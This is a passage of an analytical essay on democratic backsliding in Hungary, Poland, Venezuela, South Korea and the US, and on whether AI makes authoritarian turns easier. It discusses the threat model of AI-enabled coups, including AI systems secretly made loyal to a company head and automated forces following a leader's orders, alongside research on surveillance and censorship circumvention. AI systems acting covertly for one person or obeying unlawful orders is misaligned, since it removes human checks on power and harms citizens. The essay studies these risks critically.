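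PiS moved against the Constitutional Tribunal within a month. The outgoing parliament had filled five seats on the court, two of them before they fell vacant, and the tribunal later found those two appointments unlawful. PiS used the dispute to replace all five judges with its own, and President Andrzej Duda swore in four of the replacements in the middle of the night. At the end of December, parliament passed a law that ended the terms of the public broadcasters' managers and let a minister choose new ones.

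After that PiS moved more slowly and lost some fights. A 2017 law gave parliament control of the council that nominates judges. Another forced many Supreme Court judges into early retirement, but the EU's Court of Justice intervened in 2018 and Poland reinstated them. In 2021 parliament passed a bill that would have forced the American owner of TVN, the largest independent broadcaster, to sell its controlling stake, but Duda vetoed it.

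V-Dem lowered Poland from liberal to electoral democracy but never classed it as an autocracy. In October 2023 the governing party, PiS, came first with 35% of the vote, but opposition parties won a majority of seats, and Donald Tusk formed a government in December. Nord and colleagues find that Poland has regained 0.23 points on the liberal democracy index since 2022, but that some of the previous government's legacy has been hard to undo. The candidate backed by PiS won the presidency in June 2025 and can veto further democratic reforms.

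Poland did not become authoritarian after 2015, but people were still harmed. In 2019, the main opposition party's campaign manager had the spyware Pegasus, which is sold to governments, on his phone. Citizen Lab, at the University of Toronto, discovered it two years later. Pegasus takes over the whole phone, so an encrypted messaging app would not have protected him.

### Venezuela from 1999

Hugo Chávez, an army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidential election in December 1998 after promising to replace the constitution. He called a referendum on a constituent assembly the day he took office in February 1999. In July his supporters won more than 90% of the assembly's seats. In August the assembly declared a judicial emergency and gave itself the power to dismiss judges, and in December voters approved the new constitution.

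Private television stayed hostile to Chávez for years, and some of its owners openly favoured the coup that removed him for two days in April 2002. The government then tightened its control. In 2004 parliament enlarged the Supreme Tribunal from 20 judges to 32, which gave Chávez a secure majority, and passed a law restricting what broadcasters could show. That year a pro-government legislator published the names of people who had signed a petition for a recall vote, and officials used the list to deny them jobs. In 2007 the government refused to renew the licence of the opposition channel RCTV.

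Datasets differ on when Venezuela stopped being a democracy. Freedom House took Venezuela off its list of electoral democracies for 2008, although Chávez had lost a constitutional referendum the year before and accepted the result. Levitsky and colleagues place the start of competitive authoritarianism there in the early 21st century, without naming a year.

The opposition had its best result after Chávez's death, when it won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature in December 2015. The Supreme Tribunal, packed with government loyalists, then annulled nearly everything the new majority did. In July 2024 the electoral authority declared President Nicolás Maduro re-elected, but the opposition published tally sheets from most polling stations showing that he had lost heavily. Nord and colleagues put Venezuela among the world's lowest scorers for 2025. An American military raid removed Maduro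 from power in January 2026.

### South Korea, December 2024

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The military's decree, in force from 11 p.m., banned all political activity and put the media under its control. Troops entered the National Assembly, but 190 of the 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law about two and a half hours after Yoon's announcement. Yoon agreed to lift it before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and voters elected the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, in June.

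There were hints before the attempt. In 2023 prosecutors raided newsrooms over unfavourable reports about Yoon from the 2022 campaign. In August 2024 Kim Min-seok, an opposition legislator, warned that the government was preparing martial law, and the president's office dismissed this as a scare story. V-Dem's scores gave no warning, because in its latest data South Korea's earlier decline ended in 2023, the year before the attempt. V-Dem classed the country as a liberal democracy again in 2025.

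No one could have written or distributed a protective tool in those two and a half hours, so people used what they already had. The internet stayed up, and Lee livestreamed from his car to call citizens to the Assembly building.

### The United States, January 2025 to November 2026

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and that day pardoned about 1,500 people convicted over the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Within days he fired the inspectors general, or internal auditors, of at least 17 agencies. In February the White House took over choosing which reporters cover the president at close quarters. In March Trump signed orders against law firms that had represented his opponents, and another requiring proof of citizenship to register to vote. In September he directed federal agencies to pursue groups over views described in the order as anti-American or anti-Christian.

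In March 2026 Nord and colleagues reported that the American score on the liberal democracy index had dropped from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year, a fall of 24%. The country went from 20th to 51st in the world and lost its status as a liberal democracy. The score is back at its level of 1965, when many Black citizens still could not vote, but the recent fall happened because few institutions restrain the president.

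| Component (0 to 1) | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress as a check on the president | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Courts as a check on the president | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

The election components still have their 2024 scores. A fall of this size took Orbán more than four years, Serbia's Aleksandar Vučić eight, and the leaders of India and Türkiye about ten.

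Levitsky and Way, who coined "competitive authoritarianism" in 2002, go further than V-Dem. In *Competitive Authoritarianism in America* (2026), they argue that the United States now has such a regime. Using the eleven criteria they had once applied to 35 regimes, they found the American case comparable to Orbán's Hungary, though far milder than Russia or Serbia in the 1990s. On their account, elections are still real but no longer fair. The administration has used federal agencies to punish its opponents, including news organisations, law firms and universities. Gerrymandering and money that companies gave under pressure have made the competition more unequal. Levitsky and Way do not expect the regime to last, because American wealth, private business and civil society are too strong. Levitsky told Rupar and Benson (2026), in *Steve Levitsky on the slide into "competitive authoritarianism"*,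 that the change is "quite reversible".

The evidence against them is considerable. Four federal judges struck down the orders against law firms, and courts blocked many parts of the order on voter registration. In early 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs. About seven million people joined protests on a single day in October 2025. Langfitt reports that other scholars still see a working democracy, partly because the television host Jimmy Kimmel remains on air despite Trump's repeated calls for his firing.

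But the court record is mixed. Trump imposed a new tariff under another law soon after losing in court, and the Justice Department has appealed the law-firm rulings. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has barred lower courts from issuing nationwide injunctions and has let many disputed policies go ahead while the cases continue.

The president's party has also been losing elections. Democrats won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia in November 2025. A year later they won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), and they take control in January 2027.

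Levitsky and Way argued before the midterms that opposition parties do win unfair elections, as happened in Hungary. But if neither a victory nor a defeat for the ruling party could count against their classification of the United States, the argument has to rest on how fair the election was. Fidesz had written Hungary's electoral law, whereas American states run their own elections and the courts have stopped much of what the president tried to change. The midterms therefore make it more likely that the United States has been backsliding but has not taken an authoritarian turn.

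The midterm elections do not settle the matter, because the presidency is not on the ballot until 2028. Venezuela's opposition also won the legislature, but gained little because the courts then cancelled the legislature's powers. The equivalent test in the United States starts in January, when a hostile Congress begins to issue subpoenas and control spending. If the administration complies, V-Dem's score for Congress could recover quickly, since experts had lowered it largely because Congress did not investigate the president.

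### Whether the ratings are partisan

Some critics say such ratings reflect the raters' politics. In 2021 India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed the organisations that had downgraded his country as "self-appointed custodians". American political scientists are mostly Democrats, and the chapter on America in V-Dem's report relies partly on campaigning groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union. It also cites a tracker that counts the president's statements as well as his actions. Voters would split by party over some of its judgments. For example, it treats the end of federal diversity programmes as a loss of civil rights, but the administration's supporters think the programmes were discriminatory.

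The objection that expert ratings are biased is weaker for the biggest fall, that of the United States. Experts rated congressional oversight of the executive at 3.2 out of 4 in 2023 and 1.4 in 2025. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters. Earlier periods when one party controlled the presidency and both houses show no comparable drop in V-Dem's record. V-Dem also records declines under left-wing governments, including those of Andrés Manuel López Obrador in Mexico and Evo Morales in Bolivia. The four principal investigators who call parts of the report overstated still accept that the American fall was the largest in a single year in the country's history. Bias could well have exaggerated the fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

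### Reading off the warning time

The table compares the five sequences. For the elected governments, the timeline starts when the leader won or returned to power.

| Country | First clear sign | First limits on courts, media or civil society | Year it stopped counting as a democracy | Recovery | Sign to first limits | Sign to loss of democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | April 2010: Fidesz wins two-thirds of seats | July 2010 (court), December 2010 (media) | 2018 (V-Dem) | Opposition wins, April 2026 | 3 months | 8 years |
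| Poland | October 2015: PiS wins a majority | November 2015 (court), December 2015 (media) | Never | Opposition wins, October 2023 | 1 month | No loss |
| Venezuela | December 1998: Chávez wins | August 1999 (judges) | 2008 (Freedom House) | None by the end of 2025 | 8 months | About 10 years |
| South Korea | 3 December 2024: martial law | The same night | Never | Lifted within hours; new president June 2025 | Under an hour | No loss |
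| United States | January 2025: pardons | January to March 2025 (inspectors general, press, law firms) | 2025 (Levitsky and Way); still a democracy at the end of 2025 (V-Dem) | Opposition wins Congress, November 2026 | Days | Under a year, or no loss |

The last two columns don't measure warning time directly, because some kinds of protection become hard to build or spread much sooner than others.

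The column with the shorter times is the better guide for protection that depends on courts and regulators, because in every case the government moved against some independent institution within eight months. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner 20 months after the election, so a law limiting the state's use of personal data would have lost its independent enforcer well before most outsiders thought democracy was in danger. Anyone who wants such limits to hold has to build them into the databases beforehand or rely on a court outside the country.

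People had far longer to prepare software that they install themselves. Hungary's government never blocked Signal or Tor. Venezuela's state internet provider blocked Tor in 2018 and the government blocked Signal in 2024, some 20 and 26 years after Chávez's election and long after most observers had stopped calling the country a democracy. A Venezuelan who had waited for clear signs before installing an encrypted app, or even before starting to write one, would still have had plenty of time. This is the best evidence in these cases for waiting, but these governments were slow to censor the internet and had less technical capacity than a large rich state would have.

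South Korea, by contrast, had little warning. If the troops had kept the legislators out of parliament, people would have had only the tools already on their phones.

The length of the warning also depends on what counts as a clear sign. The American warning could be dated to January 2021, when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his defeat, which would make it four years longer. Hungary's could be dated to 2009, when Orbán told a private gathering that he hoped for one dominant political force that would govern for 15 to 20 years. These signs look clear now because of what followed. An observer who treated every populist's election as a warning would have raised false alarms about 33 of the 40 governments that Weyland counted.

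Official labels can also come too late to serve as warnings. V-Dem published its assessment of Hungary two years after the change it described, and its yearly reports could not have provided an alert during a coup attempt that lasted six hours.

### What case studies can and cannot show

Histories like these are good evidence about the order, speed and mechanism of authoritarian turns. Hungary and Poland suggest that a majority large enough to amend the constitution makes a great difference. Fidesz could rewrite any rule that got in its way, while PiS had to work through ordinary laws that a president could veto and a European court could rule against. This explanation is worth testing, but the two countries differ in too many other ways, such as Poland's large independent broadcaster, for the comparison to prove it.

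Across all the countries now autocratizing, media censorship is more common than attacks on checks and balances, and Nord and colleagues find that freedom of expression is often the first thing to decline. In Hungary, Poland and Venezuela, however, the government moved against judges first, so a small sample of cases can mislead about which early signs to watch for.

Case studies cannot show how often democracies break down. Two of these five countries lost their democracy, one is in dispute and two kept theirs, but that proportion reflects only which countries were chosen. Writers choose Hungary because its democracy broke down. An elected leader who attacks the courts, meets resistance and leaves office after one term seldom becomes a case study, so the famous cases make breakdown look like the usual result of such attacks. In Greece, a less well-known case, V-Dem has recorded a decline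 since 2020 under Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis. The country quickly lost its status as a liberal democracy, but the worsening seems to have paused in the past two years.

The best-known cases also give a misleading idea of how fast democracies break down. Hungary's slow, lawful-looking decline, the standard example of modern backsliding, took eight years. Some of the less famous breakdowns that V-Dem records were faster. Benin's democracy broke down in 2019, three years after Patrice Talon won the presidency, and Serbia's in 2014, two years after Vučić's party entered government. Mexico's took six years from López Obrador's election and Bolivia's 13 from Morales's. A planner who expected eight years, based on Hungary, would have had less time than that in three of these four countries.

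Democracies can also decline without a strongman. Peru has had seven presidents since its decline began in 2021, and voters chose only one of them directly for the post. Some scholars blame the legislature for the decline, not the executive. If they are right, people watching for a leader like Hungary's Viktor Orbán would have been watching the wrong institution.

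## Arguments that AI makes an authoritarian turn easier

Base rates and survival models come from a past in which nobody could take or keep power without the help of many people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that AI could end that dependence. If they are right, the long survival of rich democracies is a weaker guide to their future than it seems, because one cause of that survival may disappear.

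Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, has explained the argument in several interviews, including AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) and The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. It has five steps:

1. Anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out the orders.
2. Some of them may refuse, which stops some attempts and deters others.
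3. AI systems and robots will become able to do these people's jobs, and military competition between countries will push governments to use them.
4. A leader or a company could make those systems loyal to one person, or keep the best of them from everyone else.
5. A small group could then seize power without winning over thousands of people.

In Davidson's simplest scenario, a president builds a robot army and insists, as commander in chief, that it follow the president's instructions. Davidson thinks this would violate the principles of the American constitution but doubts that it would clearly be illegal, since no legislation covers such an army. In another scenario, the head of an AI company secretly makes its systems loyal to him, and the army later uses them. Davidson does not think anyone at a leading AI company is planning this, and worries more that a series of steps that each seem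 reasonable could lead to a similar outcome.

### How often refusal has stopped a takeover

The best-known example of refusal is from Serbia in 2000, when Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, 2025) recounts that police pretended not to hear an order to fire on unarmed demonstrators. Activists listening on stolen walkie-talkies realised that they had won. Chenoweth says that every autocrat relies on the cooperation of such "pillars of support", including the army, business leaders and civil servants. In its ruling removing President Yoon, South Korea's Constitutional Court attributed the quick end of martial law in 2024 partly to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

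These cases don't show how often security forces refuse orders, and that rate would be hard to calculate. Leaders who expect refusal don't give the order, so the cases where deterrence works best go unrecorded. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the same effect: a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, because they could overthrow it or let others do so. On the other hand, historians remember the times police held their fire better than the many times they fired, which makes refusal look more common than it was.

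Chenoweth finds that over the past 125 years, unarmed mass movements to remove a government or win independence have succeeded about twice as often as armed ones, but their success rate has fallen especially fast in the last ten years. Chenoweth attributes the decline to governments learning to prevent defections. They teach recruits that protesters work for foreign enemies, pay off their inner circle, split the security forces into rival units, and purge or jail anyone they suspect of disloyalty. Little of this needs AI, and the check that Davidson fears losing was already weakening.

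Soldiers' refusal also matters less in the slow turns that are now typical. Viktor Orbán never needed troops to fire on anyone, because he made each change in Hungary through a law or an appointment. In such a turn, it matters more whether judges, election officials and civil servants refuse. Davidson replies that AI could replace many civil servants too. When the Trump administration tried to fire large numbers of federal workers in 2025, one obstacle was that the state still had to function. Loyal AI systems that could do the work would remove that obstacle. Replacing judges or the officials who count votes would require changes to the law, which courts and voters would have time to notice.

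### How far AI can replace soldiers and officials

Davidson says the danger rises sharply once AI can fully replace people. Until then, a leader still depends on the people AI assists.

In the interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson expects rivalry between countries to make armies automate as soon as the technology is reliable, though Davidson grants that replacing soldiers might seem a long way off. AI-controlled drones have become much more important in war within a few years. A drone can destroy a target, but holding a parliament building against a crowd still takes people.

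Davidson also lists hacking among the dangerous abilities, and it doesn't require robots. Nobody can hack a human mind, as Davidson points out, but the more tasks an army hands to computers, the more hackers can take over. A small group that broke into those systems could paralyse the army or take control of its weapons.

The change may also be more gradual than Davidson suggests, because people can stop exercising judgment while they are still in the job. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to recommend people as targets. The army says that analysts checked each recommendation against international law. According to investigative reports, the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each one, checking only that the target was male. A person who approves whatever the machine suggests is a weak safeguard against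 a bad order. But the same analyst might still refuse to target the country's own legislators, whereas a fully automated system would follow that order unless its builders had prevented it.

That last condition is a weak point in the argument, because machines need not obey one person. Davidson proposes that governments buy only systems that follow the law and report suspicious orders to several powerful people. Such a system could be a stronger check than a human official, who can be bribed or threatened. The argument therefore depends on who writes the rules for these systems and whether outsiders can verify them.

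### Whether everyone would have the same AI

Some of the danger would disappear if opposition parties, courts and newspapers had AI as good as the government's. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how that balance might fail, using a hypothetical scenario in which an AI company's executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system before anyone else can use it, and gradually turn it to their own purposes.

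How much such a head start matters depends on how AI progress unfolds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth speeds up, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose a company's capability, on some scale, doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, and a rival follows three months behind. After a year the company is 19% ahead. After 21 months it is twice as capable as its rival, and six weeks later almost three times. If capability had kept doubling every 12 months, the lead would have stayed at 19%.

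Davidson thinks AI progress could well accelerate because AI may soon do AI research. If AI systems matched the best human experts, a field that now depends on perhaps a thousand top researchers could have millions of automated ones. The size of any head start depends heavily on whether this forecast comes true.

Even with equal access to AI models, an opposition party would have no army. Wide access would therefore help it much more against propaganda and legal manoeuvres than against the military coup that Davidson describes.

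### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The strongest evidence that AI already strengthens a government comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest there led police and other security agencies to buy from facial-recognition companies, and whether those purchases reduced unrest. It combines news-based records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government contracts, 28,023 of which were such purchases.

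Unrest led local security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When a prefecture, an area below the level of a province, had about 18 more unrest events in a quarter, its security agencies signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, against an average of 1.7. That is a large rise in unrest, since the average was 2.4 events a quarter. Unrest was very uneven, so 18 events is one standard deviation, and the matching rise in purchases was about 0.20 standard deviations.

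The effect of the purchases is harder to measure. Police buy the most AI where they expect the most trouble, so a simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused unrest. Beraja and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely protests are but is outside police control. They used 18 weather measures, together with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China, to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have. They then checked whether weather that favours unrest produced less of it in places that had already bought more AI.

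A one-standard-deviation increase in past AI purchases reduced the effect of such weather by a quarter, and AI bought together with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did facial-recognition systems bought by bodies such as public hospitals and schools. This suggests that the effect came from policing rather than from having a modern local government.

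Although the weather is random, AI purchases are not, so a prefecture that bought more AI may have changed in other ways too. Beraja and colleagues checked several possibilities, including past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' chances of promotion, and none explained the finding. In the simplest version of the analysis, the reduction narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is significant once they account for population. The researchers also say they do not believe China's stability rests mainly on AI.

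The study is better evidence about how governments keep power than about how they take it. China was a closed autocracy throughout, and its courts and newspapers could not stop the purchases. A government partway through an authoritarian turn would have less freedom to build such a system, though an earlier government might already have built one.

Two other findings matter for democracies. Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks, so the technology replaced some of the street officers who might refuse an order. Companies that won security contracts after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of nearly half, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one country can therefore make the tools cheaper and better for governments elsewhere.

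### Similar systems in democracies and autocracies

Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems that democracies already use over ten stages, from the original idea to the current state. They looked for features that help with authoritarian practices such as punishing people before they have done anything.

| System | Country | Use | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reads car number plates | Police must log a reason for each search but often enter vague ones |
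| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Find suspects in public | Officers decide what use is proportionate, with little regulation |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Flagged possible welfare fraud in Amsterdam | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel | Recommended military targets in Gaza | Analysts barely checked its output |
| IJOP | China | Flags people in Xinjiang for police | Combines medical, location and other records, and explicitly targets Uyghurs |
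| Sfera | Russia | Takes payment by face in the Moscow metro | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests in 2022 |

Researchers had expected the systems' features to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found that they did not vary with regime type. In both, the systems combined databases that the state had built for other purposes, and rules on misuse were weak. The systems did not need advanced AI either. Xinjiang's gathers data with sophisticated cameras but selects people for detention using simple rules.

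The method makes this result likely, because Sania and colleagues chose only systems already suitable for surveillance, predictive policing or control of information, and looked for features that enable abuse before considering features that prevent it. They acknowledge that six cases cannot support a general conclusion. The systems also differ more in their outcomes than in their features. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, let outsiders audit it, found that it did worse than the existing method and shut it down. Moscow's system began as a convenience for passengers, but the police later used it to arrest people before public holidays to prevent protests.

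An elected government under scrutiny can run a number-plate network without much political abuse, but a later government inherits the cameras, contracts and data and may not face the same scrutiny. This supports caution about what a democracy builds. The danger is much closer than that of a robot army, and it doesn't depend on whether AI can replace soldiers.

### AI in the hands of the opposition

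AI also helps the people an authoritarian government would want to stop. Chenoweth, who admits to knowing little about the technology, came round to this view after talking to students and activists. Movements could use AI to draft leaflets and legal documents, spot signs of infiltration, and map which generals or business leaders might abandon a ruler. Organisations with few staff now spend much of their time on such tasks.

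Chenoweth's best example comes from Russia's local elections in 2018. A group trained an algorithm to recognise how people normally put a ballot into a box, then ran it on webcam footage from polling stations. People checked the clips it flagged as unusual and found hundreds of cases of someone pushing in bundles of pre-marked ballots. No newsroom could have watched that much video. But the method depended on footage that the state had chosen to publish, and Russia stopped showing such footage to the general public before the 2021 parliamentary election.

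Sceptics can also point out that in the 1960s and 1970s many Americans feared that government computers holding everyone's records would destroy their freedom. Computers then spread, and the number of democracies more than doubled over the following decades. Optimists about technology have been wrong as well. Beraja and colleagues cite research showing that social media helped protest movements in many countries, yet Chenoweth finds that such movements now fail more often. According to Treisman, people judge vivid scenarios too likely because they can picture them, and robots surrounding the White House are one such scenario.

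These precedents are good reasons to distrust confident predictions, but they fit Davidson's argument poorly. Databases and social media changed what governments and citizens could know and tell each other, but rulers still needed people to act on that information. No earlier technology had the potential to replace most of an army or a civil service. Early fear of databases also led to the US Privacy Act of 1974, which may have prevented some of what people feared.

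### What a rising hazard does to a long forecast

If AI raises the risk year by year, a constant hazard no longer describes it. The chance of an authoritarian turn within 25 years is then

P = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₂₅),

where h₁ is the hazard in the first year, h₂ in the second, and so on. The table applies this to three invented democracies that all start at 0.1% a year, which is typical of the estimates for rich, old ones. In the second, the hazard doubles every five years, reaching 1.6% in the last five. In the third, it jumps to 2% for five years, as it might if AI became able to replace soldiers before governments had made rules for it, and then returns to 0.1%.

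| Yearly hazard | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% throughout | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 0.1%, doubling every five years | 1.5% | 14% |
| 0.1%, but 2% in years 11 to 15 | 1.0% | 11% |

After ten years, nobody could distinguish these countries by their records, but the 25-year risk is four to six times as high in the last two as in the first. In the country with the doubling hazard, half of the risk falls in the final five years.

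Few estimates of the risk have been published. Davidson discussed it over 5 and 30 years on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). Nathan Labenz, host of *The Cognitive Revolution*, summarises Davidson's view as roughly a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. Labenz does not specify a country, but the 2% is plausible only for one stable democracy or a handful of them, because coups succeed somewhere in the world far more often than that.

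By the hazard formula, 2% over 30 years is 0.07% a year, the same as Treisman's V-Dem estimate for the United States. Ten percent over the same period is 0.35% a year, or 8.4% over 25 years. The 10% is the judgment of one researcher, Davidson, who has spent years on this danger, and it has no track record or dataset behind it. It is useful mainly as a sign of scale. Davidson takes the threat very seriously but still puts it well below the risk that forecasters already see in American politics over the next few years.

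The size of the increase also depends on whether AI adds a fixed amount to the existing risk or multiplies it. Davidson's figures imply about 0.28 percentage points more risk each year, or about five times the baseline. For a democracy at the historical average of 1.3% a year, adding 0.28 points raises the 25-year risk from 28% to 33%, while multiplying by five raises it to 81%. The coup argument describes a new route to power, which suggests that AI adds to the risk. It also applies mainly to countries with highly automated armies, and few of the democracies that usually break down have such armies.

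AI could also weaken the protection that wealth seems to give democracies. A rich country may be hard to seize partly because its economy needs millions of skilled people, who can strike. Davidson expects the threat of strikes to fade if AI can do their jobs. The income estimates of Treisman and of Brownlee and Miao would then overstate the safety of rich democracies. The change would also reach all of these countries at about the same time, so their separate records of survival would be weaker evidence of their safety.

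The Chinese findings bear on a different number, the share of authoritarian turns that last. If surveillance made recovery harder and raised the share of breakdowns that last from a little under half to three-quarters, the 25-year risk of a lasting turn would rise from about 16% to about 23%, even if AI caused no additional breakdowns. Governments can also lose power in elections, as Orbán's did, and watching protesters does little to prevent that.

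## Experiments and field data on whether protective technology works

Beraja and colleagues found that surveillance reduced unrest in China, but this doesn't show that tools against surveillance would help people under a new authoritarian government. The tools would help only if people use them, they keep working after the government acts against them, and using them makes people safer or the government weaker. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, mostly in countries that were already autocracies.

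### Free access past the censor in Beijing

China's internet filtering system, known as the Great Firewall, blocks many foreign websites, including Google, YouTube and the New York Times. People can get past it with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a server abroad so the censor can't see which sites they visit. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested the effects of giving people free access to such a tool. In late 2015 they recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities, set aside the 331 who already used one, and randomly divided the rest into groups.

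| | No encouragement | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| No free tool | 185 students | 328 students |
| Free tool for 18 months | 313 students | 650 students |

The encouragement lasted four months. Students first received newsletters describing foreign news sites, then four short $2.50 quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition. The tool logged every foreign site the students visited, so the browsing results don't depend on their memory or honesty.

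Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it, although 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated the account. About a quarter of the students who activated the tool then hardly used it, and fewer than 5% of the active users regularly read foreign news. Together, these shares imply that at most about 2% of the students who received only the tool regularly read foreign news.

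Fear doesn't seem to be the main reason. The students knew that the tool kept a log, and most of them still used it for pornography at least once. A $2.50 prize was enough to change their habits, while the newsletters alone had no effect. During the quizzes, students who had activated the tool read the New York Times for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and much of the increase lasted after the payments stopped. Their reading time more than doubled the week the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, became news. At the end, 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep the tool.

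Reading foreign news changed the students' opinions. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behiors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, the newly exposed students' trust in the government was 21% lower than that of the others, and they were 64% more likely to plan on graduate school abroad. They were no more likely to plan to protest. The information also spread slowly. When one student learned of a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. Using these figures in a simple model, Chen and Yang concluded that China's censorship could survive if many more students got free tools to bypass it, but perhaps not if all of them were also encouraged to read foreign news.

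The experiment probably understates demand, because it left out everyone who already had a tool, 22% of participants at the more prestigious university. It also measured only news reading, which is one use of such tools, among people who had grown up without foreign news and didn't know what they were missing. Yang told the American Economic Association that "we need to tell people where to look", but citizens of a democracy that had just turned authoritarian would already know where to look.

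### What people do when a government blocks a service they use

On 29 September 2014, during mass protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected 419,279 public Instagram posts tagged with a location in mainland China from the weeks before and after. Anyone still posting after the block must have been using a VPN or a similar tool. The average number of people in the sample who posted each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier level.

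VPN Express went from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China in one day, and the rate of new Twitter sign-ups there rose more than sixfold. Most of the new Twitter users followed entertainers and sports stars, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as existing users. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked, including those on the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, got about 160,000 more views than in the week before. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who only wanted their photographs back gained a way to reach other blocked sites. They estimate that 8 to 16 million people got past the block, though the figure depends on rough assumptions about how many users tag their location.

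Even so, nearly half of the users stopped using an app they had used habitually. Hobbs and Roberts expect the gateway effect only where the censorship is sudden, the blocked service has no good substitute and punishment for evasion is unlikely. A patient government can avoid all three conditions. China slowed Google down for about four years before blocking it completely, and it made VPNs harder to use within months of blocking Instagram. A crisis can also raise demand for circumvention. In *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2020) found that the pandemic led more people to bypass the firewall.

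The Instagram case supports building protective tools in advance and letting people install them when the need arises. Millions of people installed a VPN app within days of needing one, and nobody had to persuade them to do so beforehand. But the apps already existed, and engineers who had started writing them on 29 September would have been far too late.

### Use during shutdowns in Iran

That works only while people can still download and activate an app. In June 2025, during a twelve-day war with Israel, Iran cut about 90% of its international internet traffic. Banks, government sites and domestic apps kept running on a national network the state had been building since the early 2010s. Miaan Group's *Iran's 'Stealth Blackout'* (2025), written with two other internet-access organisations, gives usage figures collected from the makers of several tools.

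| Tool | How it works | Use in Iran in June and July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Psiphon | Switches between several ways of connecting | 1.5 million users at the height of the shutdown, about a third of normal |
| BeePass | VPN | More than 500,000 daily users when the war began |
| Ceno | Users pass web pages to one another | From 600 active users to nearly 8,000 in four weeks |
| Tor bridges | Unlisted computers that lead into the Tor network | Connections surged during the blackout |

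Miaan Group calls the result a success because more Iranians stayed online than in the 2019 shutdown. But 1.5 million people is less than 2% of Iran's population of about 90 million, and the authorities often slowed connections so much that only text got through. The toolmakers who supplied the data also have an interest in showing that their tools work.

Demand for these tools was high. *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour, 2025) reports a rise of about 707% in searches for VPNs. But the authorities blocked the one-time codes from abroad that many secure apps send to confirm a new user's phone number. As a result, people who had not installed Signal before the war might not have been able to register, while those who had could at least open it.

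Gazzetta's *Resilience runs through people* (2026) describes a survey of 900 people in Iran two to six weeks after the shutdown. Only about one in eight of those who strongly needed outside access used a tool effectively. Some didn't know such tools existed, and others set one up but found that it didn't do what they needed. About 57% of the need for news was met, but only 38% of the need to contact family and 39% of the need to work or handle money. Gazzetta ran the survey through Telegram, which Iran blocks, so the respondents were probably better than most Iranians at getting past censorship, and the true success rate may be lower.

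Three-quarters of those who knew about the tools had helped somebody else use them, and friends were the most common source of information. A democracy could prepare by having enough people who already know how the tools work, which doesn't require writing any software. The same survey found that more than half of the most successful users worried about their privacy, partly because a free VPN could be a trap set by the security services.

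Iran's later shutdowns went further. In January 2026, during protests of unprecedented size, the government cut the internet completely for several weeks. No app can get around a complete cut, so the only alternative was Starlink, a satellite service that requires a special terminal. Owning one is punishable by prison, according to Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). A second shutdown lasted from 28 February to 26 May, according to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026), and was the longest any country had imposed.

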